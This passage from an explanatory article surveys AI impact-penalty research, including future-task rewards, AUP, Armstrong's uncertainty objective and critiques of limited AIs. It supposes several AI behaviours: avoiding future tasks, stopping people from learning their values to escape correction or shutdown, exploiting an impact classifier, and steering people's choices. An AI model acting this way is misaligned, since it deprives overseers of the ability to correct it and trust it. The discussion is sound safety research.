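| 8 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | cannot reach the goal | 0 |

The agent loses reward if it makes a task harder but gains nothing by making one easier. It also ignores tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so it lets the customer eat. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without randomness, this method removes the incentive to interfere and gives the same incentives as relative reachability. They leave worlds with randomness to later research.

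The delayed-objective model rewards an AI for gaining ability, AUP penalises it, and the future-task method with a reference agent does neither. The right choice depends on what the AI would do with the extra ability. A penalty discourages something useful if the AI would use that ability to do the next task better, but a reward is dangerous if the AI might use it to avoid being given the next task.

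In small grid worlds, the exact version of the method left the sushi alone and avoided every side effect. As in the earlier tests, a reward for being able to return to the starting state failed when the task required an irreversible step. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. When a neural network estimated the extra reward instead, the agent caused an average of about one side effect per episode, compared with three without that reward.

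Krakovna and colleagues set the weight of the extra reward as high as they could while the agent still completed its task, or nearly did in the case of the neural network. Designers could do the same without measuring side effects, so these results are more realistic than those of earlier tests, in which researchers chose the weight by true performance.

The method could also support value learning directly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which future tasks are likely, or using the extra reward as a starting assumption when the agent learns a reward function from people. A household robot would then begin with a general reluctance to destroy things. Feedback could teach it that breaking eggs is fine, and it wouldn't need separate feedback about every vase.

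### Whether a measure can do without human values

A penalty that treats all change alike can favour the worse of two outcomes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases 10 tonnes of poison and another releases 50 tonnes of oxygen, and both make the same amount of product, the AI will choose the one that releases poison at any penalty weight above zero. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on change would discourage that too.

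AUP lets designers choose auxiliary goals that distinguish good effects from bad ones. But Lindner and colleagues point out that designers would then have to specify those goals correctly for every situation, which is the kind of problem the penalty is meant to solve.

Some critics doubt more generally that a measure can be objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophe) and useful (still letting the AI do what people want) at the same time. Any two are easy to combine. For example, if the task score never exceeds 1, a penalty of 2 for doing anything is objective and safe, but it isn't useful because the AI will never act.

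The critics give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading Go professionals. If people had cared more than anything about humans remaining the best players, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure has to give AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours, so any limit strict enough to prevent the catastrophe would also ban AlphaGo in our world, where it is harmless.

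Defenders reply that human goals do not have this form. People can recover from losing at Go, if necessary by switching the program off, whereas real catastrophes destroy their ability to pursue many different goals. This is a good answer for most disasters, but some human goals do have the form the critics describe. For example, if people want never to cause extreme suffering, a single case makes that goal permanently impossible to meet.

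The defenders' answer also relies on a fact about what people want, so the measure no longer relies only on facts about the world, as a crude measure is supposed to. That may not matter much, because the measure can still save work if the facts about values it needs are much easier to supply than a complete account of values.

Limiting power probably requires fewer of these facts than limiting all change, since a penalty could use almost any goal that depends on resources to detect a takeover. However, goals chosen at random might mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules, so choosing them still requires some judgement. A limit on power would also not help in the chemical plant, because neither reaction makes the AI more powerful.

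Designers could also teach an AI what counts as impact. Naiff and Goel give several reasons to expect this to be easier than teaching it values:

- The AI needs an accurate measure only for actions with a low impact. For the rest, it just has to know that the impact is too high.
- Overestimating an impact makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous.
- People agree about impact more than they agree about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland had a large impact.

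They suggest settling remaining disagreements by using the highest rating anyone gives. This is cautious, but it could make the AI useless if it has to satisfy many people. If each of a million people independently misjudged one harmless action in 100,000 as having a huge impact, the rule would forbid more than 99.99% of harmless actions. Naiff and Goel propose training a separate classifier on human judgements of impact, and accept that the AI might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

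Lindner and colleagues propose combining the measure with human judgement, which avoids some of these problems. The AI could treat a high penalty as a sign that it should ask a person, instead of subtracting the penalty. The AI in the chemical plant would ask about both reactions before running either, and someone could tell it that poison is bad and oxygen is harmless. The measure only has to detect that something important may be about to change, and people decide whether the change is good. This works only if the AI describes the change honestly and people have time to answer.

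### Building uncertainty into the objective

An AI in the delayed-objective model knows that it will eventually learn its true objective. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) considers an AI that may never be fully certain of its objective. He argues that designers already know a lot about how their objectives go wrong, and should include that knowledge in the objective.

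In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point for every turn it takes. The shortest route goes over a baby. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over the baby, so the robot goes round the baby and crushes some vases. They could ban that too, but the robot would then do the next harmful thing they had not thought of.

Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. He writes the objective as

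V = W + Δ

where W is the designers' best attempt to say what they want and Δ represents what they know about its likely errors. Suppose examples show that people value about one object in six, and lose 10 points when the robot crushes one of those. Crushing an unknown object then costs 10/6, or about 1.7 points on average, so the robot will take one extra turn to avoid it but not two. Its best route in the example takes nine turns and crosses two objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

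People also tend to underestimate how much they have left out. They might first say that they value one object in twelve, change this to one in nine after a few accidents, and then settle on one in six. The robot could notice the pattern and assume one in three. Each unknown object would then carry a penalty of 3.3 points, and the robot would take up to three extra turns to avoid it.

This works when the robot knows what kind of mistake to expect. But people might value some objects only in pairs, or need only one of each type. Armstrong wants the AI's model to be rich enough to include such possibilities, even those nobody has put into words. Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, asked how an AI would find a terrible harm that the designers had confidently scored as zero. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was still more of an aspiration.

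In the delayed-objective model, the value of keeping options open falls to zero as the expected wait for the true objective grows without limit, and the best the AI can do is maximise the average reward over its prior. The robot in the grid also maximises the average reward over its prior, so its safety depends entirely on how well Δ describes the designers' mistakes.

Wei Dai also objected that an AI with permanently vague goals would waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. Armstrong answered that a known loss may be better than a likely disaster from maximising the wrong thing, especially if extra resources benefit people less and less.

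Suppose there are ten candidate descriptions of human values, all equally likely, and only one is right. An AI could divide its resources equally among them or use them all on one. If value is proportional to resources, and using resources on the wrong candidates does no harm, both strategies achieve 10% of the possible value on average. If value grows with the square root of resources, dividing them guarantees 32%, while using them all on one candidate still averages 10%.

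A harder objection to answer is that the AI would have a reason to stop people from working out what they really value. If they did work it out, their aims would no longer match the AI's vague ones, and they would want to change it or switch it off. Wei Dai concluded that an AI would also need to accept correction, and that its safety would come mostly from this willingness. Armstrong said that he had not designed the proposal to produce an AI that accepts correction, and that it was closer to a design for a low-impact AI.

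### Whether a limited AI needs human values first

Many researchers hope to build an AI that can safely do one limited task, like copying the strawberries, and give it human values afterwards. Armstrong later argued that this order is impossible. A powerful AI affects the world even when it only orders supplies, and people's knowledge that it exists also has effects. To keep its effects small, it has to decide which effects matter, and that depends on human values.

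The strawberry task itself leads to choices of this kind. Suppose the AI builds a swarm of tiny machines to copy the cells. Afterwards it has to destroy the machines, keep them or give them to someone, and each option could have large consequences. The AI cannot tell from the instruction to "do nothing else" which to choose.

Armstrong thinks the AI would also have to apply human values to situations nobody has met before. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) describes this as extending a concept sensibly when circumstances change. An AI that has learned from photographs to recognise hot dogs might have to decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as one. A powerful AI might similarly have to decide what counts as harm or consent when it invents a new technology.

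Other researchers agree that an AI needs to know something about human values but doubt that it needs to know everything. It could behave like a well-meaning assistant who explains the options and asks what to do. For the strawberries, people could decide before the work starts that the AI should destroy any leftover machines. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations don't need to closely resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. According to the essay, though, an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motivations happen to allow.

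Asking works less well when the AI can influence the answer. If a person's choice depends on how the AI orders the options, the AI is partly making the decision. Suppose a friend sends the person a new moral argument, and the AI suspects that a hostile system wrote it to manipulate the person. Passing it on is risky, but blocking it cuts the person off from honest discussion. The AI would need to distinguish a good argument from a merely persuasive one, which is hard even for people. These problems are unlikely to arise with strawberries, but they probably would if people relied on an AI for advice about politics or ethics.

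### Doubts about whether limited AIs would help

Even a perfect measure of impact might not be very useful. A limited AI does less than an unlimited one and needs more computation, since it also has to work out how well it could pursue other goals. Developers in a race would be tempted to weaken the limit or remove it. If 20 developers had a powerful AI and each independently had a 5% chance of removing the limit in a given year, the chance that at least one would that year would be 64%.

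Developers would also have to make the AI adopt the limit, which Turner and colleagues consider the harder problem. A formula that balances a task against future options does not show how to train an AI that cares about that balance, and they think most of the work is understanding how AI systems generalise from their training.

Some critics doubt that a single large accident is the main danger. They expect AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people depend on systems they do not understand and can no longer choose their future. Each step might have a small impact. People would also want AI to help them negotiate treaties, improve institutions and prevent dangerous uses of technology, and an AI that did these things well would have a large impact. A measure of change cannot distinguish this help from the gradual loss of control that the critics fear.

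Supporters reply that limits would at least slow things down, because no single AI could change the world very much. This requires some control over the total effect of many AIs, which most measures do not provide. Supporters also hope that limited AIs could answer technical questions, including how to build an AI that shares human values. Acting on the answers would have a large impact, so people would have to check them without help from the penalty.

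Several researchers who want a temporary safeguard prefer a quantilizer or another mild optimiser to an impact penalty. A slightly wrong penalty can give the AI a reason to cause harm it would not otherwise cause. A quantilizer avoids this problem, but it is not specifically designed to avoid side effects, so it may cause harmful ones.
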